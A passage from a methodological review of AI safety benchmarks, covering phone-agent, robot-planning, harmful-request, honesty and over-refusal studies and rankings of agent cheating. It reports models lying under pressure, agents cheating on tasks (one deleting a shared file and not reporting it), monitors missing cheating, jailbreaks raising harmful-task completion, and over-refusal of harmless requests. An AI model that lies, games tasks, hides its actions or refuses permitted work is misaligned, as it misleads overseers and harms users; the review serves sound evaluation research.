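### Phone agents that do nothing useful

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, took this approach with agents that operate a smartphone. Their benchmark, PhoneSafety, has 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese apps. At each one, the agent sees the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and chooses the next action. In one case, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant is also harmless, but it isn't evidence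 of caution.

Each case has one action marked safe and one marked unsafe, and an action that matches neither counts as doing nothing useful. The table covers the 684 cases that a program could score. "General ability" is the agent's success rate on a separate set of 7,168 ordinary phone steps. The last column excludes cases where the agent did nothing useful.

| Agent | General ability | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe when it acted |
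|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
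| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

A test that recorded only harm would rate AutoGLM 9B slightly safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their unsafe rates are 9.5% and 10.4%. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 489 of the 684 cases, compared with 189 for Gemini. When they did take one of the two marked actions, they chose the safe one this often:

$$\text{AutoGLM: } \frac{130}{130 + 65} = 66.7\% \qquad \text{Gemini: } \frac{424}{424 + 71} = 85.7\%$$

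One in three of AutoGLM's relevant actions was therefore unsafe, compared with one in seven of Gemini's. If AutoGLM got better at operating a phone but its choices did not improve, its unsafe rate could rise from 9.5% towards 33%.

Small models are not always too incompetent to cause harm. GELab-Zero 4B has less than half AutoGLM's parameters, but it took a relevant action almost twice as often, and only 20.2% of those actions were safe. When the user's instruction was itself harmful, GELab-Zero 4B chose the safe action in 0.5% of cases and the unsafe one in 69.8%.

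Tang and colleagues also showed that making an agent less capable can make it look safer. They took the screenshots away from five models on a subset of 200 cases. The average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

Not every "useless" action shows inability. In 98 cases across the eight agents, the agent asked the user what to do when the action marked as safe was something else, such as tapping a particular button. Counting these cases as safe would raise AutoGLM's safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5%. Instructions also affect how often agents take useless actions. When Tang and colleagues told the agents they could act with less confirmation, Gemini's share rose from 30.0% to 46.5% on the 200-case subset, even though its weights hadn't changed.

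Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. Across the eight agents, general ability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing safely when acting. That contrast depends heavily on AutoGLM, which has by far the lowest general ability. Without it, the correlations are 0.79 and 0.71. Seven agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the data are compatible with a fairly strong link between ability and safe choices.

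### Each model is scored on different cases

The last column of the table is a conditional rate, because it covers only the cases in which the agent took a relevant action. Those cases differ from agent to agent, so AutoGLM's 66.7% and Gemini's 85.7% are in effect scores on two different tests. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out the number of cases behind each score:

| Situation | AutoGLM: safe when it acted | Gemini: safe when it acted |
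|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 31 of 95 (33%) | 150 of 165 (91%) |
| Action that needs the user's confirmation | 80 of 80 (100%) | 149 of 168 (89%) |
| Risk of doing more than the user asked | 18 of 19 (95%) | 54 of 79 (68%) |
| Deceptive screen | none | 50 of 54 (93%) |
| Unnecessary permission | 1 of 1 | 21 of 29 (72%) |

About 90% of AutoGLM's cases come from the first two situations, compared with 67% of Gemini's. Gemini would score about 88% with AutoGLM's mix, so the difference in mix doesn't explain the gap between their overall scores. The overall scores also don't show that AutoGLM did much worse than Gemini on harmful instructions but better on confirmations.

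AutoGLM's perfect score on confirmations may partly reflect inaccurate taps. An agent gets credit for asking the user to confirm as soon as it chooses that type of action, but a tap counts only if it lands near the marked target. If an agent tries to tap "pay" and misses, the program records a useless action, and the conditional rate leaves out the bad decision.

A conditional rate can also depend heavily on which cases are included. Tang and colleagues selected 102 cases in which both marked actions were taps in clearly separate places. GELab-Zero's rate on these was 65.0%, more than three times its overall rate. AutoGLM took neither action in any of the 102 cases, so its rate could not be calculated.

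As with InjecAgent's invalid replies, we can bound the effect of the missing cases by assuming first that the agent would have chosen safely in all of them, then unsafely in all of them. AutoGLM's safe rate would be 90.5% if it had chosen safely every time it did nothing useful, and 19.0% if it had chosen unsafely. Gemini's range is 62.0% to 89.6%, which overlaps AutoGLM's, so we can't tell which agent would choose more safely if both could always act. GELab-Zero's range of 10.5% to 58.5% is entirely below Gemini's, so Gemini would be safer than GELab-Zero on these cases whatever the two agents did in the ones they missed.

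Comparing two agents only on cases where both acted, as De Marez and colleagues did with factual questions, would leave out the situations the weaker agent can't handle, and those may be the most worrying.

### Planning ability and danger avoidance in robots

The largest study of this kind across model sizes, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), tested the plans that 23 models wrote for robots. Of these models, 18 were open, ranging from 3B to 671B parameters. In one example, the instruction is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The model receives a formal description of the situation, including that a child is near the table, but has to work out the danger for itself. A program then checks the plan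 against hidden rules about which actions are dangerous in which circumstances.

Zhang and colleagues scored 1,044 difficult tasks in three ways:

- *Feasibility* is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, safely or not.
- *Safety* is the share for which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger.
- *Safety intention* is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, even if the plan wouldn't work.

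To score safety intention, the program changes the situation before each step to make that step possible. For example, if the robot tries to put the knife in a closed drawer, the program treats the drawer as open and continues. A careful plan that contains such a mistake can therefore still count as safe in intention.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each score against the logarithm of total parameters:

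| Score | Gain per tenfold increase in size | Ratio to the gain in feasibility | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 26.8 points | 1 | |
| Safety | 12.0 points | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| Safety intention | 4.5 points | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.34 |

Larger models were much better at making plans that work, and only slightly better at avoiding danger. The three scores are related roughly as follows:

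$$\text{safety} \approx \text{feasibility} \times \text{safety intention}$$

A line fitted to this product explains 99% of the variance in safety across all 23 models. If safety intention barely changes with size, the open models' gains in safety must come mostly from producing more plans that work. Someone who looked only at the safety score might conclude that larger models have better judgement.

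The lines have no family terms, so differences between developers could have distorted them. But the pattern is much the same within the Llama 3.1 family. Feasibility rose from 3.9% at 8B to 21.7% at 70B and 52.5% at 405B, while safety intention was 45.9%, 55.7% and 52.0% at those sizes.

Safety intention may still give weak models some undeserved credit. For Llama 3.1 405B, the product of feasibility and safety intention is 0.525 × 0.520, or about 27%, but its actual safety score is 21.6%. The product is too high because the model's unworkable plans avoided danger more often than its workable ones. Among workable plans, 41% were safe. Among the rest, the share that avoided danger was

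$$\frac{52.0 - 21.6}{100 - 52.5} = 64\%$$

This may be because the safe plan typically needs one more step than the unsafe plan, which gives a careful model more chances to make a mistake. But the scoring may also favour broken plans. The scoring program skips any action that doesn't exist in the task, and the formal definition would count even an empty plan as safe in intention, because it triggers no danger. People who checked 50 plans agreed with the program about all of them, which suggests that clear errors are uncommon. Still, nearly all of the smallest models' plans were unworkable. If such plans get too much credit, the small models' scores are too high, and safety intention rises with size by more than the measured 4.5 points.

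Some models avoided danger much more often than the trend predicts. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 81.4% for safety intention, and two Gemini Pro models scored above 70%, while every open model scored between 38% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues extend the trend line and calculate that an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5. That figure isn't reliable as a literal estimate, but it makes size an implausible explanation for GPT-5's score. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the score either. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek V3.2 raised feasibility from 51.4% to 99.3%, but raised safety intention only from 46.4% to about 57%. Training is therefore the most likely cause, though the developers haven't published enough about it to show which part mattered.

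### Does a failed attempt count as safe?

Tests of harmful requests also need a rule for scoring a model that tries to help and fails. The AgentHarm and HarmBench benchmarks use opposite rules.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. One task is to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport. The agent gets credit for using the right tools, using them in the right order, writing to the right address and including the right details. Its harm score is the share of these checks it passes. A refusal normally scores zero, and so does an attempt that fails every check.

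For most behaviours, HarmBench counts any clear attempt by the model to carry out the behaviour as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its capabilities. The table also includes PhoneSafety, which puts attempts at the unsafe action that miss their target in the third category.

| What the model does | AgentHarm | HarmBench, most behaviours | PhoneSafety |
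|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | no harm | attack failed | safe |
| Tries and fails | little or no harm | attack succeeded | nothing useful |
| Tries and succeeds | high harm | attack succeeded | unsafe |

The first rule suits someone who wants to know how much harm an agent would do today. HarmBench's rule is better for testing whether safety training has worked, and its results are less likely to change when the model becomes more capable. But it treats a useless answer and a dangerous one as equally bad, so it can make a weak model look more harmful than it is.

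A weak model can top a safety ranking based on AgentHarm. In an audit of several agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues defined AgentHarm safety as one minus the harm score. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 models, with a safety score of 0.89, but it answered only 30.4% of GPQA's science questions correctly. That was the second-lowest GPQA score in the group, and guessing would get about 25%. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 77.2% correctly and had a safety score of 0.77.

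Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score, 28.0%, but a safety score of only 0.35, so low capability can't be the whole explanation. The Llama model may have refused most tasks, failed at them, or both. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests make both refusal and failure plausible, because the largest Llama 3.1 model refused 88.3% of the harmful tasks and models in the family often struggled to write tool calls in the required syntax.

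AgentHarm lets researchers separate unwillingness from inability. A second judge checks the whole run for refusals because, as *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent may refuse only after it has used some tools. Researchers can also calculate the score for only the tasks the agent didn't refuse. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, such as emailing a consulate to report a lost passport, that needs similar skills.

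For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harm score was 13.5% with plain requests and 68.7% with a jailbreak, while refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the jailbroken tasks that it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions of the tasks. It had the skills to do the tasks, so its low score on plain requests came from refusing. If a small model had the same 13.5% harm score but also failed most of the harmless versions, the score would be weak evidence about its willingness to help.

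### Lying and being wrong

Tests of honesty have a similar problem, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying separately from error in *The MASK Benchmark*. (Ren also led the *Safetywashing* survey.) They count a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model believes, whether or not that belief is true.

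The test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by requesting a press statement that would look better with the wrong figure. Neutral prompts request the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no claims, two more questions check related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief.

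If the rate was above 5% and a model writes that it was below 5%, the model has lied if it believes the rate was above 5%, but is inaccurate and honest if it believes what it wrote. A test that compared only the statement with the truth would mark the model wrong in both cases.

Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, the share of examples without a lie. Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

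The negative correlation probably overstates how much less honest the larger models are, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie under this definition. Ren and colleagues don't count such cases as lies, and they found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of examples and lies in half of those, while a large model has one in 90% and lies in 45% of those. Their honesty scores are

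$$1 - 0.50 \times 0.50 = 75\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.90 \times 0.45 = 59.5\%$$

The large model scores as less honest even though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief. Leaving out the examples where a model has no consistent belief would fix this, but the two models would then be scored on different questions, the same problem as in PhoneSafety. The best report would give both scores and the share of examples in which each model had a consistent belief.

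The 27 models also come from five families with different post-training, so compute may not have caused the difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that design choices and fine-tuning explain the honesty scores better than capability from pretraining does. Simply telling Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points, with no change to its size or training.

### When the test hides what a small model can do

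The opposite error is to conclude that a small model lacks an ability when it only struggles with the test's format. Developmental psychologists have long had this problem with young children, who may know the answer but not understand the question. They call such extra difficulties "task demands".

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models from 1B to 70B using more and less demanding versions of each task. To test grammar, for example, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the easier version, they skipped the question and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. For reasoning problems, the model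 had to write the answer in the demanding version, while in the easier one they compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options.

Models generally did better on the easier versions, and the gap tended to be widest for the smallest models. This link with size was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family, however, the gap on grammar and the reasoning tasks hardly changed with size.

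Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of the 7B OLMo model on analogies and word prediction, and it showed its abilities earlier in training on the easier versions of the tasks. Researchers who used only the demanding versions could therefore conclude that an ability first appears at a certain size or stage of training, when smaller models or earlier checkpoints already had much of it.

None of these experiments tested safety, but the same effect could bias a safety comparison in either direction. A small model may look less safe than it is when it has to recognise danger and reply in a complicated format. It may look safer when the task itself is harmful and the reply must be in that format, because it fails to produce anything that counts as harm.

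More recent experiments suggest that extra demands can also change how safely a capable model acts. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 robot tasks without changing the dangers. Across seven models, feasibility fell by 15.0 points and safety intention by 10.9. GPT-5-mini still made workable plans almost every time, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points. A separate test of planning ability would not have revealed this drop.

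Language had a similar effect in PhoneSafety. When Tang and colleagues translated the instructions into English and left the screens in Chinese, Gemini's unsafe rate rose from 7.5% to 20.5%, while its rate of useless actions rose only from 30.0% to 32.5%. The share of its relevant actions that were safe fell from 89% to 70%. So even a rate that leaves out failures to act depends on the setting, and a comparison of two model sizes could come out differently in another language or with a more cluttered task.

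## Comparisons across families and developers

The most common way to compare models' behaviour is to give the same test to released models from several developers and rank the results, sometimes within a size band. This is also the weakest way, because the models can differ in almost everything. The ranking shows which models did better on the test but very little about why.

Comparing only models of similar size may barely narrow the differences in their safety behaviour. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests to which it gives unsafe content. One of its benchmarks, OR-Bench, has about 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful and 655 harmful ones. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.04% to 40.70% and harmful compliance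 from 0% to 29.71%. The 17 models between 7B and 9B spanned both full ranges.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

These six models show how differently models of about the same size can behave on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
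| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |

Llama 3 8B refused about one in nine harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 7B almost never refused them, but it gave unsafe content in response to nearly a third of harmful requests. Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, did badly on both measures, and Qwen2.5 7B did well on both.

Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Among the other 20, the correlation is about −0.40, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With 20 independent models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the data fit either no relationship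 or a moderate trade-off.

The true correlation between two faults can be zero across developers even if each developer can reduce one only by increasing the other. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and tested them on 270 harmful instructions and a harmless version of each. The correlation between violating medical ethics and refusing harmless instructions was only −0.10 across all 72 models, but −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. These samples are small, but the results suggest that differences between developers can hide a trade-off that each developer faces.

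### Does family matter more than size?

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that safety behaviour is stable within a family across generations and sizes, and that post-training therefore shapes it more than size does. (They use "family" broadly, for all of a developer's generations.)

Their data do support a large effect of post-training. DeepSeek built its R1 32B model from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, so it has the same size and original pretraining as Alibaba's own instruct model. Yet its harmful compliance rate was 15.69%, while the rate for Alibaba's model was zero. Silma 9B, an Arabic-focused model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, had a rate of 15.35%, while Google's version had zero. Family labels can also mislead, since a ranking by developer would treat the two models in each pair as unrelated.

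The evidence that family matters more than size is much weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether families differed by more than the variation within them would predict, and neither result was significant (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). The test seems to have covered only six models. Comparing three generations of Llama with three of Qwen, using their published over-refusal rates on ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, gives exactly the reported result. Those six models all have 7B or 8B parameters, so the test can't compare the effects of family and size.

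The Llama models were not especially stable either. Their over-refusal rate on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 17.08% in Llama 3, then fell to 8.61% in Llama 3.1. The paper's discussion of the trend gives only the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 figures, which makes the change look gradual.

Size may matter a lot for over-refusal. In OR-Bench's full results table, all five models of 32B or more refused fewer than 0.4% of harmless requests, compared with only two of the 17 smaller models. The larger models come from four developers, so one company's practices can't explain the pattern, though some of these models are also newer. DeepSeek's 32B model complied with harmful requests about half as often as its 7B model.

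### Unequal practice for the test

Developers also differ in how well their training prepares a model for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might, for example, include many multiple-choice questions in the pretraining text, or choose the text mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Either can raise a model's score without training it on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

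Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, from 70M to 70B parameters, on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. To allow for differences in compute, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N$$

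where *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, the training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, it used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

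Equal scores after tuning don't by themselves prove that practice caused the original gap. The extra training might have taught the older models things that newer models had learned in some other way. Two further experiments make practice a more convincing explanation:

- **Recreating the gap.** Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older models with copies of the same models that they had tuned on the task data. The tuned copies gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared when the originals and the copies all received further tuning.
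- **Changing the format.** On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When they listed the same answers as options A to D, a large gap appeared. On MMLU, removing the list of options made the gap disappear.

The newer models were therefore mostly better at multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

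Unequal practice can change how model families compare. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute in much the same way. In the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, the average model moved 7.7 places, and one moved 21.

These comparisons match models by training compute, not size. Newer models usually train on more text per parameter, so a newer 8B model can still be more capable than an older one after both have had the same practice. For example, Llama 3 8B was roughly as capable as Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of training compute.

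### Why equal tuning is awkward for safety tests

Equal tuning suits tests of ability, including safety tests that mainly measure ability, such as whether a model recognises a dangerous situation. It suits tests of propensity much less well, because the tuning can change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and another refuses 40%. If a researcher trains both on 100,000 examples of refusals, both might refuse 98%. This would show that both models can learn to refuse, but it would erase the difference between the products people use. Equal safety training made sense for Chang and colleagues, who were studying the effect of pretraining. A ranking of finished assistants, however, should reflect differences in their safety training.

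Tuning on harmless examples in the test's format would not avoid the problem. Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data can make models comply with more unsafe requests, and that the size of the increase varies between models.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still train on similar questions. Testing the same behaviour in several formats is often better, because a developer is less likely to have prepared its model equally well for all of them.

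A researcher can also compare each model with an altered copy of itself. For *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) edited the weights of four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series to remove most of their tendency to refuse. They defined a model's safety gain as

$$\text{safety gain} = \text{unsafe rate of the edited copy} - \text{unsafe rate of the original}$$

Two models might both give unsafe answers 10% of the time, while their edited copies do so 60% and 25% of the time. The safety gain is then 50 points for the first model and 15 for the second. The second model's gain may be smaller because it was worse at harmful tasks to begin with, which a ranking of the originals would not show.

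Yoon and colleagues used the method to compare languages and found that safety training usually reduced the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests more in other languages than in English. They compared each model with its own copy in the same language, so they did not attribute a model's general weakness in Korean, for instance, to safety training.

The edited copy only approximates a model without safety training, and the editing may remove too much or too little. A difference in safety gain is also a poor guide for someone choosing an assistant. In the invented example, both original models give unsafe answers 10% of the time, though their safety gains differ.

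### Twenty models are not always twenty observations

Results from models in the same family partly duplicate each other. If a developer trains models of five sizes on the same refusal data, testing all five provides less information about developers in general than testing one model from each of five companies.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. At 0, two models from the same family are no more alike than any other two, and at 1 they behave identically. For an average taken over *n* models in families of equal size *m*, the effective sample size is

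$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 20 models in four families of five, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, this gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{20}{1 + 4 \times 0.6} = \frac{20}{3.4} \approx 5.9$$

The 20 models therefore carry about as much information as six models from six unrelated families. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8.

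Adding more models from the same four families would hardly help. However many sizes the researcher tested, the effective sample size could not exceed 4/0.6, or about 6.7. Adding one model from each of five new families would raise it from about 6 to about 11.

The loss also affects correlations between two behaviours that families share. If 20 models provide only as much information as six, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.81, rather than 0.44, to be significant. This makes the already unstable correlations from small panels even less reliable.

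The formula applies to questions about differences between families, such as whether open models are less safe than closed ones. When measuring how behaviour changes with size within each family, similarity between the models can help because it removes other sources of variation. Five sizes of one model can give a fairly precise trend for that family, but not for families in general.

Researchers can account for the relatedness of models in several ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated standard errors that treat each family as a group. Enevoldsen and colleagues used a family term, which also keeps a family with many models from counting as many independent observations. Neither method can make up for information missing from the sample, and both work badly when there are only a few families.

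### A case with four families

Nakao and Takemoto's study of hospital robots shows what can happen when a sample has many models but few families. Each of the 72 models received a description of a patient's room and a harmful instruction, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. It could refuse or reply with commands for the robot. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the response violated medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%.

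The differences between families were large. Claude models averaged 13.5%, while the 17 Llama-based models averaged 80.7% and all exceeded 60%. Larger and newer open models tended to have lower rates, so Nakao and Takemoto used a mixed-effects regression on 45 open models to separate the possible causes. The regression estimates the effects of size and release date, and how much families vary once those effects are accounted for.

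An increase of one standard deviation in log size was associated with a 10.5-point lower violation rate, and an increase of one standard deviation in release date with a 13.0-point lower rate. The estimated remaining variation between families was zero. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that size and recency may largely explain the differences between families, but caution that four families are too few for a firm conclusion.

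With so few families, the estimated variance between them is quite likely to be zero even when they do differ. In a simplified study with four families of 11 models each, where family accounts for a tenth of the remaining variance, the estimate would be zero by chance more than a quarter of the time. If family accounted for a fifth, the estimate would still be zero about 15% of the time.

The estimate strongly affects how much we can learn from the sample. If family really makes no difference, the 45 models count as 45 independent observations for estimating an average, but they would count as only about six if the intraclass correlation were 0.6.

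Many of the models are also more closely related than the regression's family term captures. The study includes 14 medical models, each of which another team or company made by tuning a general-purpose model that is also in the sample. A medical version of Llama 3 8B is likely to resemble Llama 3 8B more than it resembles other Llama models, but the regression has no term for this similarity.

Release date is also hard to separate from family. Meta released all the general-purpose Llama models in this study in 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma releases continue into 2026. The high Llama rates could come from Meta's training or from methods common in 2024, and the regression can distinguish these only by assuming that release date has the same effect in every family. Refitting the regression with a separate fixed intercept for each family would help check the effect of size.

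The medical models provide a better-controlled comparison, because each has the same size and pretraining as its general-purpose partner. The medical model had a lower violation rate than its partner in seven of the 14 pairs, and the average difference was only −3.4 points. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their partners, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. The 4B version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its partner, but the 27B version was safer.

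The two studies also report opposite safety results for the Llama models. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe content in response to fewer than 0.5% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. In the hospital study, Llama was the least safe family. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training a model to refuse in conversation may transfer poorly to tasks where it has to write commands in a strict format. If so, Llama models could be cautious in conversation but unsafe when writing such commands.

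### Ranking closed models

The sizes of most leading closed models are undisclosed, so rankings of them compare products. A recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

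Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table combines results from Gray Swan, Faisal and the news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
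| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8% is useful evidence for someone choosing an agent for similar work, whatever caused it. Small gaps need more caution. A difference of 3 points could come from a single scenario, since a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

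The ranking can't show how size affects cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4 Neon and to Google's faster, cheaper tier. Flash is probably smaller, but its higher cheating rate could come from its size, its training or its lower capability. Without the parameter counts, a researcher can't place the two models in size bands.

The ranking cannot support a simple claim about Google either. Google's best and worst results in the table are 54.8 points apart, slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

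The developers at the top look more consistent, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence about those seven models, but each company probably used similar methods for all its models, so the result is closer to two observations than seven about what makes a model honest.

An earlier test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the two companies in the opposite order. AISI looked for cheating in its tests of cybersecurity skills. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from July 2026 of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, and of 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models. The models were older than those in Gray Swan's table, and the tasks were different. OpenAI may have improved more quickly, or its models may do relatively better on ordinary tasks than on cybersecurity ones.

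### Judges, prompts and reasoning settings

The way researchers run and score a test can add further differences. AISI used a language model to label cheating in each agent's actions. This monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as minimums. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its detection tool found and aren't absolute claims about any model. Missed cases won't change the ranking if the monitor misses the same share of cheating in every model, but the comparison will favour a developer whose models cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

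*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program, rather than a monitor, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of exploits much more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

Judges agree much more about some behaviours than about others. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B label every answer. The over-refusal rates from the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, while the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. Most disagreements involved answers that gave partial help or added a warning. Developers train their models to use warnings to different degrees, so the choice of judge can favour one developer over another.

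Al Hasan and Biswas also report a manual check of 50 XSTest answers on which the two judges disagreed. The checker agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts can't both be right, because the checker could agree with at most one judge on each answer, so they should total no more than 50. Another table in the paper reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check. The manual check therefore gives no reason to trust one judge over the other.

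A judge can also come from the same family as the models it scores. Both of Al Hasan and Biswas's judges belong to families in the audit. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, GPT models wrote most of the instructions and judged all the answers, and GPT models were among those tested. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias and recommend adding a judge from another family. Having people score a random sample of answers from each developer's models would show whether a judge systematically scores its own family more leniently.

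The same prompt can affect some models much more than others. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly for the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, but individual changes ranged from a 13.0-point fall to a 3.3-point rise. With the reminders, MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Models could therefore rank quite differently with and without the reminders. In cybersecurity tests, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating on average but increased it in four of 22 models.

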